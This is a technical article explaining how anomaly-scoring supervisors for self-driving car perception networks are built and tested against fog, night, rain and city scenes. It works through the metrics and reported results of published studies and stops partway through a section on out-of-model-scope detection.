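# Testing perception supervisors for self-driving cars with simulated and recorded changes of scene and weather

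## What a perception supervisor does and what counts as a distribution shift

A self-driving car gets much of its information about the road from a perception network, a deep neural network that turns camera images into a list of objects, a map of which pixels are road, or steering commands. Engineers train the network on a large collection of labelled images, and it tends to work well on new images that resemble them. A perception supervisor, also called a safety monitor or safety cage, runs alongside the network as the car drives and estimates whether its output for each image is reliable. To test a supervisor, engineers give it images of conditions that should trigger an alarm, such as fog, night, rain or an unfamiliar kind of street, and count its alarms on these and on images of ordinary driving.

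### How a network can be confidently wrong

Networks that sort images or pixels into classes usually end in a step called softmax. The network computes a raw number $z_i$ for each class, and softmax converts these into shares:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest softmax share is an unreliable measure of the network's confidence, even though the shares are positive and add up to one, as probabilities do. Softmax leaves no share for "none of these", so a network with the classes road, vehicle and pedestrian divides the whole of 1 among them whatever is in front of the camera. The shares also depend only on the differences between the raw numbers. Raw numbers of 4 and 1 give exactly the same shares as −4 and −7, so an image that produces weak evidence for every class can get as high a top share as a clear image of one class. And if the training images contain no fog, nothing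 in training penalises a confident answer on a foggy image.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), lists this overconfidence among the reasons why testing before release is not enough. It also notes that a trained network has no written specification to test against, and that nobody can check every image the car might meet.

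### Where the supervisor sits

*Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) describes a supervisor that computes an anomaly score $s(x)$ for each camera image $x$. The supervisor uses either the image itself or values from the perception network as it processes the image. A higher score means the image is less like the training data. If $s(x)$ exceeds a fixed threshold, the supervisor raises an alarm and the software switches to a "safe track", a simpler controller without machine learning that engineers can check and certify by conventional methods.

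The safe track is hard to build because even a simple controller needs to know where the lane and the other cars are, and in a car that relies on cameras, this information comes from the same network whose output is in doubt. As Ferreira and colleagues note, designers therefore often resort to handing control to the driver or braking hard. A handover is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be dangerous on a highway. So a false alarm can itself create danger, besides being annoying.

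### Three ways to compute an anomaly score

The cheapest score uses the softmax output directly:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

A network with two classes, vehicle and pedestrian, might produce the raw numbers 4 and 1 on a clear image. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, the shares are 0.95 and 0.05, and the anomaly score is 0.05. On a murky image, the raw numbers might be 1.2 and 1.0, which give shares of 0.55 and 0.45 and a score of 0.45, close to the two-class maximum of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the supervisor accepts the clear image and rejects the murky one. But it would also accept a foggy image that produced the raw numbers 4 and 1. The score works only to the extent that the network is less confident on unfamiliar images, so it fails when the network is overconfident on them.

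A second approach ignores the perception network and models the normal images themselves. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train the pair on normal images only, say a sunny highway. It becomes good at rebuilding sunny highways and, with luck, bad at rebuilding anything else, so the difference between the image and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, for instance $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, can serve as an anomaly score. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds probabilities to this. Its encoder produces a distribution $q(z|x)$ over codes rather than a single code, and the trained model gives a lower bound on how probable it makes the image:

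$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term on the right is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from its code. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of codes for this image is from $p(z)$, the distribution the model assumes for codes in general. The anomaly score is minus the right-hand side, so a badly rebuilt image or an unusual code raises it. Henriksson and colleagues used this bound in 2019 for a supervisor whose normal condition was a sunny highway.

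The remaining score goes back to the perception network, but compares its output with its own past outputs. Engineers run the training images through the network and keep the outputs that were correct. For each class $c$ they compute the mean $\mu_c$ of those output vectors and their covariance matrix $S_c$, which records how much each number usually varies and which numbers vary together. At run time the supervisor takes the new output vector $o$, looks up the class that the network predicted, and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the training outputs of that class:

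$$d_c(o) = \sqrt{(o-\mu_c)^{\top} S_c^{-1} (o-\mu_c)}$$

For a single output number, this is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. If correct "road" outputs have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02, an output of 0.85 is five standard deviations from the mean. For a class whose correct outputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.10, an output of 0.85 is only one standard deviation away, which is not unusual. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) computed this distance for every pixel of a street scene, using up to a million correctly classified training pixels for each of 19 classes.

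The softmax score needs only the perception network's final output. The Mahalanobis distance needs either that output or values from an inner layer, plus the labelled training images to estimate the means and covariances. The VAE needs no access to the perception network, so a separate team can build it, or build it for a network whose internals the supplier keeps secret. However, Ferreira and colleagues remark that two networks trained on the same images do not necessarily learn the same features. A VAE can therefore reject fog that the perception network handles well.

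An aviation experiment shows how large this problem can be. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests two monitors on a network that finds runways in landing images. One checked only whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges fell within the usual range of the training images. The other compared values from the network's last layer before the output with those of correct training detections. Under the heaviest artificial fog, the network erred on 29% of the images. The image monitor caught nearly all of these errors, but only because it rejected about 95% of all images, including most of those the network got right. The network monitor rejected 17% of the images and missed almost three quarters of the errors. Neither monitor would be much use in that fog. The image monitor was deliberately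 crude, and a VAE might do better, but it would have no more information about how much fog the runway network tolerates.

### Inliers, outliers and AUROC

A test needs images from the conditions taken as normal, the inliers, and images from outside them, the outliers. In the 2019 work by Henriksson and colleagues, for example, sunny highway images are the inliers, and foggy highway and city images are the outliers. With a threshold in place, every inlier that raises an alarm is a false alarm and every outlier that raises none is a miss. Moving the threshold trades one against the other, and testers who do not want to commit to a threshold usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen inlier:

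$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\big)$$

Suppose two inliers score 0.05 and 0.40 and two outliers score 0.30 and 0.60. The outlier scores higher in three of the four inlier-outlier pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance.

A supervisor can have a fairly high AUROC and still miss most outliers when its false alarm rate is kept low. Henriksson and colleagues tested the softmax score on small everyday photographs, using the public image collections CIFAR-10 as inliers and Tiny ImageNet as outliers, and got an AUROC of 0.857. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the supervisor caught only 28% of the outliers, far fewer than most people would guess from that AUROC. Some of the images with the very lowest anomaly scores also counted as errors. Both results are partly due to the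 set-up, because Tiny ImageNet, like CIFAR-10, contains animals and vehicles, and the scoring treats every outlier as misclassified even if the network named it correctly.

### What can change in front of the camera

A distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a network was trained on and the kind it now receives. For driving, it helps to distinguish three cases: familiar things look different, the car is in a different place, or the scene contains a kind of object that the network has no class for.

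Fog, night and rain belong to the first case, called covariate shift. Fog changes the pixels in an image of a car, but the correct label is still "car". In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. Camera defects, such as blur or dead pixels, also count as covariate shift. A backup camera can help with these defects, but not with fog.

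A change of place is messier because it changes several things at once. When a car leaves the highway for the city, the light and the camera may be the same, but the layout, the mix of objects and their distances all differ. In a 2024 paper, Henriksson and colleagues took three networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities, and ran them on other driving datasets. They measured accuracy by intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and the true region of a class divided by the area the two cover together. One of the networks, PSPNet, scored 82% on Cityscapes images held back from training, 73% on held-back images from KITTI-360, recorded in Karlsruhe, and 47% on images from the United States in the dataset BDD100K. The Mahalanobis score was also a weaker supervisor where the network was less accurate: its AUROC as a filter on pixels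 fell from 0.89 to 0.76 to 0.63 across the three datasets.

Geography alone does not explain all of this, because recorded datasets from two places nearly always differ in other ways too. Some of the BDD100K cameras do not point straight ahead, and KITTI-360's labelling builds on that of Cityscapes, which favours KITTI-360 in the comparison.

Unknown objects are a different problem. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network was trained on Cityscapes. The Cityscapes classes do not include dogs, so the network cannot label the dog correctly even in clear weather. Researchers often test for this by merging two image collections whose classes do not overlap. To test the supervisor on changes of appearance and place, they use sets of foggy, dark or rainy images and sets that go from highway to city. These changes can also involve unknown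 objects, since a city street may contain things that a highway network has no class for. Hodge and colleagues classify a change of operating domain as covariate shift, giving the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, but this is right only if the network's classes cover what the car meets there.

Papers define "semantic shift" differently. Ferreira and colleagues use it for known kinds of object with unusual attributes or in unusual positions, such as pedestrians in winter clothes or an overturned truck. Dario and colleagues also include entirely new classes.

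### Why testers construct the data

Testing a supervisor in real fog is hard because dense fog is rare in most places, and driving an unproven system through it endangers people. Hodge and colleagues list cost and danger among the reasons why datasets for safety-critical systems are unbalanced. Real weather also can't be repeated. If a supervisor raises an alarm in fog, the tester cannot drive the same stretch again with the same traffic and no fog to find out whether the fog was the cause.

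In a simulator, the tester can keep the road and the traffic the same, change only the weather, and attribute any difference in the anomaly score to that change. Henriksson and colleagues also suggest changing the colour of the surrounding cars, which should not set off an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues compare such tests to fault injection, in which engineers break a system on purpose to see whether its safeguards react. They found that most papers on distribution shift build their test sets by adding artificial disturbances to images or by setting the weather and light in a driving simulator such as CARLA. Testers can instead select night or rain recordings from an existing collection of real drives. These recordings have real light and come from real cameras, but the tester cannot control the rest of the scene.

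### Monitors under study in 2025 and 2026

The three scores above are old for this field, but current surveys still include them or their descendants. Dario and colleagues sort run-time monitors by what they check. Some check explicit rules about the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work), often using data from other sensors. Some compare the input with the training data, as the VAE does. The rest look for signs of failure in the network itself. Dario and colleagues put both the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance in this last group, although most of the literature calls them out-of-distribution detectors. Their reason is that an odd value inside the network may come from an unfamiliar image or from a misreading of a familiar one, and one cannot tell which from the value alone.

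*TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring 3D object detectors, divides monitors differently, into those that use the detector's confidence, those that predict its accuracy on the current frame, those that look for disagreement between sensors or over time, and those that draw on past experience. Other work puts more weight on whether people can understand the monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) builds one from fuzzy rules, which are if-then statements whose conditions can hold to a degree, and reports that it guarded against hazardous misperceptions without making the perception component unavailable. Several standard classifiers it was compared with raised so many false alarms that the car would hardly have used its perception at all.

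The newest methods reviewed by Hodge and colleagues use foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on very broad data. One method uses CLIP, a model that places images and sentences in a common space. Engineers describe the normal scene in words, such as clear, bright, open roads, and images far from that description count as outliers. Other researchers monitor the planner, the part of the system that plans the car's path, rather than perception. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether reading a planner's internal values improves failure prediction when a monitor already has the car's own state and the planned trajectory, and calls this question underexplored.

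It is unclear how many of these methods are ready for use in a car. Ferreira and colleagues report conflicting experimental results across the literature, and an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers got unsatisfactory results from several methods that had done well in their original papers. In the runway experiment, on the ordinary test images without added fog, all three kinds of monitor together caught about half of the network's errors. They also rejected correctly read images amounting to 31% of the whole test set, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for deployment in a safety-critical system.

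## A first test worked through: a highway supervisor shown fog and city streets

Supervisors are hard to compare when every team picks its own images and measure of success. To address this, Henriksson and colleagues' 2019 framework proposed a fixed set of inlier and outlier images and a fixed list of metrics for any supervisor that gives each image an anomaly score. They worked on it within SMILE II, a Swedish research project that ran from October 2017 to September 2019. According to *SMILE II*, the project page of the funding agency Vinnova, the partners wanted a safety cage that helps perception systems reach reliable decisions, and they demonstrated two versions in the driving simulator Pro-SiVIC.

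Under the framework, a supervisor may use the training images and the perception network's internal values, but its designers must not tune it on the outliers. Any two supervisors that read these values must read them from the same network.

### The images

The framework has six test cases. Two use small pictures, one testing handwritten digits against characters from other alphabets and the other testing the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10 against those of Tiny ImageNet. Two use Pro-SiVIC, with sunny highway driving as the normal condition and either fog or city streets as the outliers. The last two use DR(eye)VE, a collection of recorded drives, with night or rain as the outliers.

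Henriksson and colleagues chose the highway because highway pilots may be among the first fully self-driving products. Their table of datasets lists 7,629 sunny highway images for training, 788 for testing, 787 foggy outliers and 488 urban outliers. Their text instead gives "around 7,500" inliers in one place, and 8,413 training and 787 test images in another. The table's training and test images add up to 8,417, so 8,413 may be a slightly wrong count of all the highway images. The difference of one test image is negligible, but the training count matters because a supervisor trained on all the highway images would already have seen the ones in its test.

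The foggy images are the test images with fog overlaid, so each has a sunny counterpart with the same road, traffic and camera position. Because the urban images have no such counterparts, a tester can't tell which of a city street's many differences from the highway caused a high score.

### Four plots and seven metrics

Three of the plots describe the supervisor alone. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the share of outliers that the supervisor catches, also called recall, at each false alarm rate. The precision-recall curve replaces the false alarm rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Precision is more informative than the false alarm rate when outliers are much rarer than inliers, as they are on most roads. The third plot shows separate histograms of the anomaly scores for inliers and outliers.

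The fourth plot, the risk-coverage curve, also depends on the perception network. Coverage is the share of images that the supervisor accepts, and risk is the network's error rate on those images. To draw the curve, testers sort all the test images by anomaly score and accept them one at a time, starting with the lowest score. Henriksson and colleagues count every outlier as an error, whatever the network outputs.

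Suppose the pool holds four inliers and two outliers, and the network misreads one of the inliers. The order from lowest to highest anomaly score might be: correct inlier, correct inlier, outlier, correct inlier, misread inlier, outlier. If the supervisor accepts the first two images, coverage is 0.33 and risk is 0. If it accepts four, coverage is 0.67 and risk is 0.25. If it accepts all six, risk is 0.5. The network errs on one in four inliers, so at a coverage of 0.67 the supervisor has brought the error rate back to its level on inliers alone. Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), treats this curve as the link to safety requirements, with a safety engineer deciding how much risk is acceptable and reading off the remaining coverage.

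The seven metrics summarize the plots as numbers. The softmax supervisor monitored VGG16, an image-classification network that correctly classifies 91.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The variational autoencoder (VAE) had no perception network to monitor.

| Metric | Meaning | Softmax score: CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet | VAE: sunny against foggy highway | VAE: sunny highway against city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
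| AUROC | Probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier | 0.857 | 1 | 1 |
| AUPRC | Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.836 | 1 | 1 |
| TPR05 | Share of outliers caught at a 5% false alarm rate | 0.284 | 1 | 1 |
| P95 | Precision when the supervisor catches 95% of the outliers | 0.623 | 1 | 1 |
| FNR95 | Share of outliers accepted when the supervisor rejects 95% of the inliers | 0.0022 | 0 | 0 |
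| CBPL | Largest coverage at which the network regains its normal accuracy | 0.2264 | not applicable | not applicable |
| CBFAD | Largest coverage at which the supervisor accepts no outlier | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

### Reading the results

The softmax column is easier to judge as image counts. The pool contains 10,000 inliers and 10,000 outliers. A P95 of 0.623 means that when the supervisor catches 9,500 outliers, it also raises about 5,750 false alarms, which is 57% of the inliers. To restore the network's 91.9% accuracy, the supervisor can accept only 22.64% of the pool, or about 4,530 images. The network classifies about 4,160 of those correctly, compared with 9,190 if it ran on all the inliers alone, so restoring the accuracy loses more than half of the network's correct answers. The small FNR95 represents 22 outliers on which the network was more confident than on 95% of the inliers.

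The VAE separated the sunny highway perfectly from both the fog and the city. The two results were identical in every metric except the last, but the histograms showed that the city images' scores were closer to those of the normal images than the foggy images' scores were. Henriksson and colleagues therefore concluded that city streets were the harder set for this supervisor. They make a good argument for plotting the scores, since the AUROC is 1 whether the gap between the histograms is wide or narrow.

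The last metric seems to point the other way, with 0.62 for the city and 0.50 for the fog. But these two numbers contain no information about the supervisor beyond the fact that it made no mistakes. Henriksson and colleagues do not spell this out, but a calculation from their own counts reproduces both values. A perfect supervisor can accept all the inliers before it lets in an outlier, so its coverage at that point is simply the share of inliers in the pool:

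$$\frac{787}{787+787} = \frac{787}{1574} = 0.50 \qquad\qquad \frac{787}{787+488} = \frac{787}{1275} \approx 0.62$$

The city scored higher because there were fewer city images. With ten times as many, the value would have dropped to 0.14 for the same flawless supervisor.

### How much a perfect score proves

The 2019 test included no perception network, so the VAE's two perfect scores do not show that its alarms would have prevented any errors. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge this and leave out the risk-coverage curve for the VAE. The gap is serious because the results are consistent with two possibilities. The highway VAE might be as wasteful as the image monitor in the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, or it might reject exactly the images that a perception network would misread.

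The task may also have been too easy. Fog makes an image paler and lowers its contrast, so a single number, such as the average brightness or the spread of the pixel values, might have separated the foggy images from the sunny ones just as well. City streets have more edges and less open sky than highways. Henriksson and colleagues did not compare their supervisor with a simple rule based on such differences. If a rule this simple also reaches an AUROC of 1, the test can't be used to distinguish a good supervisor from a crude one. The paper also doesn't state whether the training and test images came from separate drives. If they came from the same drives, the test inliers are near-copies of training images, and low scores for them are unsurprising.

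The framework was meant for comparing supervisors, but the paper contains no comparison, because the softmax score was run only on the small photographs and the VAE only on the simulated roads. Three of the six cases have results. The DR(eye)VE cases, the only ones with real driving, have none, so all the evidence on driving comes from one simulator.

Henriksson and colleagues also question whether supervising one deep network with another improves safety, since a VAE is itself a deep network. They tentatively answer that safety engineers often use two independently built components for the same job, and that the idea deserves more study. Testers would also need to check whether the two networks fail independently, since fog might mislead both.

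### Why fog could have scored as normal

The fog result is still notable because the VAE could easily have scored fog as less anomalous than familiar images. Its anomaly score is the negative of a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so the method relies on unfamiliar images being less likely under the model than familiar ones. A few months earlier, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) had shown in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this assumption can be badly wrong.

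They trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle images, and then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each colour value of an image, so fewer bits mean a more likely image. Held-out CIFAR-10 images needed 3.46 bits and the house numbers needed 2.39, so the model assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to the kind of image it was trained on. VAEs did the same, and averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result. Images of a single flat colour were the most likely, at 0.589 bits. A Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

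A bell curve in many dimensions shows how this can happen. Take 1,000 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all of them are 0, at about $e^{500}$ times the density of a typical sample. Yet in practice no sample comes close to that point, because some of the 1,000 numbers are always far from 0. A supervisor that used likelihood alone would rate that point as the most normal.

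For images, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the difference in average log-likelihood between a new set and the training set by an expansion around a reference image $x_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\log p] \;\approx\; \nabla \log p(x_0)^{\top}(\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{train}}) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\text{new}} - \Sigma_{\text{train}})\big\}$$

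The first term depends on the difference between the average images $\mu$. The second depends on the difference in the spread $\Sigma$ of the pixel values, multiplied by the curvature of the log-likelihood. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so a set with less spread than the training images gets a positive second term and a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average images, but SVHN has less spread, so the difference in likelihood comes mainly from the second term. For a simplified version of Glow, the calculation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN at almost any parameter setting. Nalisnick and colleagues also tested this directly by moving all pixel values closer to mid-grey, and the likelihood of the images went up.

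Fog does something similar. Suppose a sunny image has pixels of 40 and 200 on a 0–255 scale, and fog mixes each of them half and half with a pale grey of 220. The pixels become 130 and 210. Their variance falls from 6,400 to 1,600, which by the argument above should make the image more likely and lower its anomaly score. But their mean also rises from 120 to 170. Nalisnick and colleagues assume equal means in their analysis, and the average value of each pixel differed by less than 38 between their two image sets. With bright fog the first term matters too, and it can raise or lower the likelihood. Perhaps the VAE detected the fog in the Pro-SiVIC test because the fog was bright. If so, the same VAE might miss a darker or greyer fog. A tester could check this with the sunny and foggy twins by thickening or darkening the fog step by step and watching the score.

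Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the problem more broadly to simple images. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until only a flat colour remained, and the likelihood rose as the image became simpler. They also compressed images from a dozen datasets with lossless methods such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9. Compressed size alone would have detected outliers about as well as the generative models did.

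This makes the city result less impressive. A city street is probably more complex than a simulated highway with a lot of sky and asphalt, so a file-size rule might also have given it a higher anomaly score, without any model of what a highway looks like. The fog result is harder to explain by file size, because fog smooths images and should have lowered their scores.

### Corrections to the likelihood score

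Serrà and colleagues proposed subtracting the complexity. Their score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. An image is suspicious if the trained model needs many bits for it compared with a general-purpose compressor. A foggy road that compresses to 1.5 bits but costs the model 2.5 has a score of 1.0. A sunny road that compresses to 4 bits and costs the model 3 has a score of −1.0, and is correctly the more normal of the two, although its raw likelihood is lower. (The numbers are invented.) For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. It was less useful against images that resemble CIFAR-10, and with another model, PixelCNN++, it made the result on Tiny ImageNet slightly worse.

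*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) follows the bell-curve argument and checks whether the likelihood is close to its usual value, so an unusually high likelihood also counts against an image. The test needs a batch of images, which a car could collect from consecutive camera frames. But these frames resemble one another, so ten of them carry much less information than ten separate images. The test can also miss a change of data entirely. With a Glow model trained on faces, it rated the CIFAR images as more typical than held-out faces.

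Serrà and colleagues had not tested their correction on VAEs, the kind of model in the highway test. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) did so in *Likelihood Regret* and found that it failed in some cases. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the complexity correction detected SVHN well but got an AUROC of at most 0.054 on pure noise, which the plain likelihood detected perfectly. They also found that their VAEs reconstructed many outliers well, contrary to the hope that an autoencoder will reconstruct poorly anything it was not trained on.

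Their own score uses the two halves of the VAE separately. The encoder first outputs a distribution of codes for the image. The supervisor then keeps the decoder fixed and searches for the code distribution that gives the image the highest likelihood bound. The improvement in the bound is called the "regret". It is small for familiar images, where the encoder's distribution is already nearly the best one, and larger for unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.161 to 0.876. The images were tiny, and the search still took up to 0.3 seconds for each, too slow for a camera that delivers dozens of frames a second. On LSUN and CelebA, two sets whose textures resemble those of CIFAR-10, the AUROC stayed around 0.7.

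*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, newer generative models that learn to generate images by removing noise step by step. It proposes a complexity correction for them too. Most of the experiments behind these corrections used images of about 32 by 32 pixels. The highway VAE used images of 320 by 192 pixels, so it may fail in different ways.

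### How the training of the network changes the supervisor

Henriksson's group later studied supervisors that read the perception network, again using CIFAR-10. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021; presented at a conference in 2019), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues trained the image classifiers VGG16 and DenseNet in three ways: plainly, with randomly altered copies of the images, and with altered copies plus a changing learning rate. After every tenth pass through the training data, they tested two supervisors against Tiny ImageNet. One was the softmax score. The other, OpenMax, compares the network's outputs with those typical of each class and moves part of the total to an extra "unknown" class.

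Overall, the AUROC rose almost linearly with the network's accuracy. For the softmax supervisor, it went from 0.805 on a VGG16 with 86.1% accuracy to 0.875 on a DenseNet with 94.6%. This suggests that making the network more accurate also improves the supervisor.

The outliers with the lowest anomaly scores did not follow this trend. When the changing learning rate raised DenseNet's accuracy from 93.1% to 94.6%, the softmax supervisor's AUROC rose from 0.848 to 0.875, but its FNR95 doubled from 0.0024 to 0.0049. (The paper's table lists these values under P95, but the P95 and FNR95 columns must have been swapped, because precision at 95% recall cannot fall below about 0.49 with equal numbers of inliers and outliers.) Henriksson and colleagues suggest that this probably happened because late fine-tuning makes the network overconfident on images it has never seen, and because the two image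 sets share some classes. They add that a low FNR95 is probably more important than a high AUROC in a safety-critical application. A developer who picks the network with the best accuracy and AUROC could therefore choose one whose supervisor makes more of the most serious misses.

In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) extended the study to four networks, three supervisors and three sets of outliers: Tiny ImageNet, SVHN and random noise. The added supervisor, ODIN, makes a small calculated change to the image and rescales the softmax so that inliers and outliers react differently. The straight-line relation held only for Tiny ImageNet. SVHN showed a weaker upward trend, and random noise showed no clear pattern.

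The authors also added a metric, coverage at a fixed error rate of 10%, because CBPL penalizes accurate networks, which have a higher accuracy to get back to. The choice of metric affects the ranking. With the softmax supervisor and Tiny ImageNet, VGG16 scored higher than DenseNet-121 on CBPL (0.41 to 0.38) but lower on the new metric (0.48 to 0.50). Coverage values are also hard to compare between the papers. For VGG16 with the softmax supervisor on the same two image sets, the 2019 framework reports a CBPL of 0.23 and the first follow-up reports 0.45, at similar accuracy and AUROC. The reason for the difference is unclear.

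The most worrying result is that a supervisor can perform very differently on networks with nearly the same accuracy. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by up to 10% on Tiny ImageNet and up to 20% on SVHN. Poor tuning could explain this for OpenMax and ODIN, but the softmax score varied too, and it has nothing to tune. On pure noise, the softmax supervisor's AUROC was 0.99 with DenseNet-121 and 0.33 with VGG16. This means that VGG16 was usually more confident on noise than on real photographs, which a developer could not have known from the training accuracy.

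A test result for this kind of supervisor therefore applies only to one trained version of one network, and a manufacturer that retrains the network on new images has to test the supervisor again. The highway VAE doesn't depend on a perception network, but it also had to be trained, and its two perfect scores come from a single trained copy.

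## Deciding which scenes the supervisor should reject

The highway VAE got its perfect scores because Henriksson and colleagues had defined every foggy image as an outlier, so any alarm in fog counted as correct. The same alarms might have scored badly under another definition. An alarm can count as correct because the scene is outside the conditions the engineers designed the car for, because the scene is unlike the training images, or because the perception network is wrong about it. Testers have to choose between these definitions before they score a supervisor, since every score depends on the choice.

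### A hundred foggy frames

Suppose a car's perception network processes 100 frames of fog, reading 70 correctly and misreading 30. Fog is excluded from the design conditions and absent from the training images. One supervisor raises an alarm on all 100 frames, and another only on the 30 misread ones.

| Supervisor | If fog is the reason to reject | If a network error is the reason to reject |
|---|---|---|
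| Alarms on all 100 frames | 100 correct alarms, no misses | 30 correct alarms, 70 wrong ones |
| Alarms on the 30 misread frames | 30 correct alarms, 70 misses | 30 correct alarms, no misses |

Each supervisor is perfect in one column and poor in the other. Suppose the test also includes 100 clear frames, and that the network misreads 4 of them but neither supervisor rejects any. The scores for rejecting fog stay the same. But if supervisors are supposed to reject the frames the network misreads, even the one that rejected all the fog now misses 4 of 34 errors.

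The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues closely resembles this example. Their design conditions exclude fog, so by that rule the image monitor did very well when it rejected almost every image in the heaviest fog. But 70% of its alarms in that fog were for images that the network had read correctly.

### Outside the operational design domain

The British specification *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) divides the conditions that make up an ODD into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and moving elements, such as traffic and the car's own speed. The driving system has to monitor these conditions on the road, and if the car leaves the ODD, the system may bring it to a safe stop.

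Engineers can define the ODD before they train any network, and they can check many of its conditions with other instruments, such as a satellite positioning receiver or a rain sensor. Dario and colleagues point out that rule-based monitors of this kind are open to verification and certification. An alarm outside the ODD can be right even when the network reads the image perfectly, because heavy rain, for example, affects the grip of the tyres as well as the camera. Hodge and colleagues also note that nobody can assume the system's safety guarantees hold outside the ODD.

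However, no list of conditions covers everything on a road. For example, a mattress on a dry highway at noon may not violate any rule in the car's operational design domain (ODD). ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for describing ODDs, acknowledges this limit and distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real conditions in the place where the car will drive.

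The data may not match the ODD's rules either. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of their 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside the ODD, and they removed the rest. Their ODD monitor also could not detect the fog that the ODD excluded, because the data included the aircraft's position and attitude but no weather records.

### Unlike the training data

Under this definition, usually called out-of-distribution detection, a supervisor should reject the mattress if the training images contain nothing like it. Testers do not need to label the objects in an outlier image, only to know that it comes from a different source. The definition is also sensibly cautious, because engineers have evidence of the network's accuracy only on images like those they trained and tested it with.

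It is hard to decide how much a scene must differ from the training data before the supervisor should reject it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. It isn't obvious whether images at factor 2 are outliers, because the network still gets four in five of them right. The tester's choice of label determines whether rejecting these images counts as a correct detection or a false alarm.

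### Wrong for this network

Guérin and colleagues argue that testers should drop this question and judge a supervisor by the network's errors. If $f(x)$ is the network's output for an image $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer, the network's scope is the set of images it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect supervisor accepts every image in $D_f$ and rejects all others. This task is called out-of-model-scope detection. Out-of-distribution detection serves as a stand-in for it, but an imperfect one, because the network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly or misread a familiar one.

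To find out how often this happens, they treated three collections of small images as normal and paired each with nine sets of outliers. Three sets contained unfamiliar classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes chosen to fool the network. Testing two networks on each pairing made 54 scenarios. They then simulated a supervisor that rejects every outlier and accepts every inlier, and counted the network errors it caught. Such a supervisor is easy to simulate when the tester knows which images are outliers.

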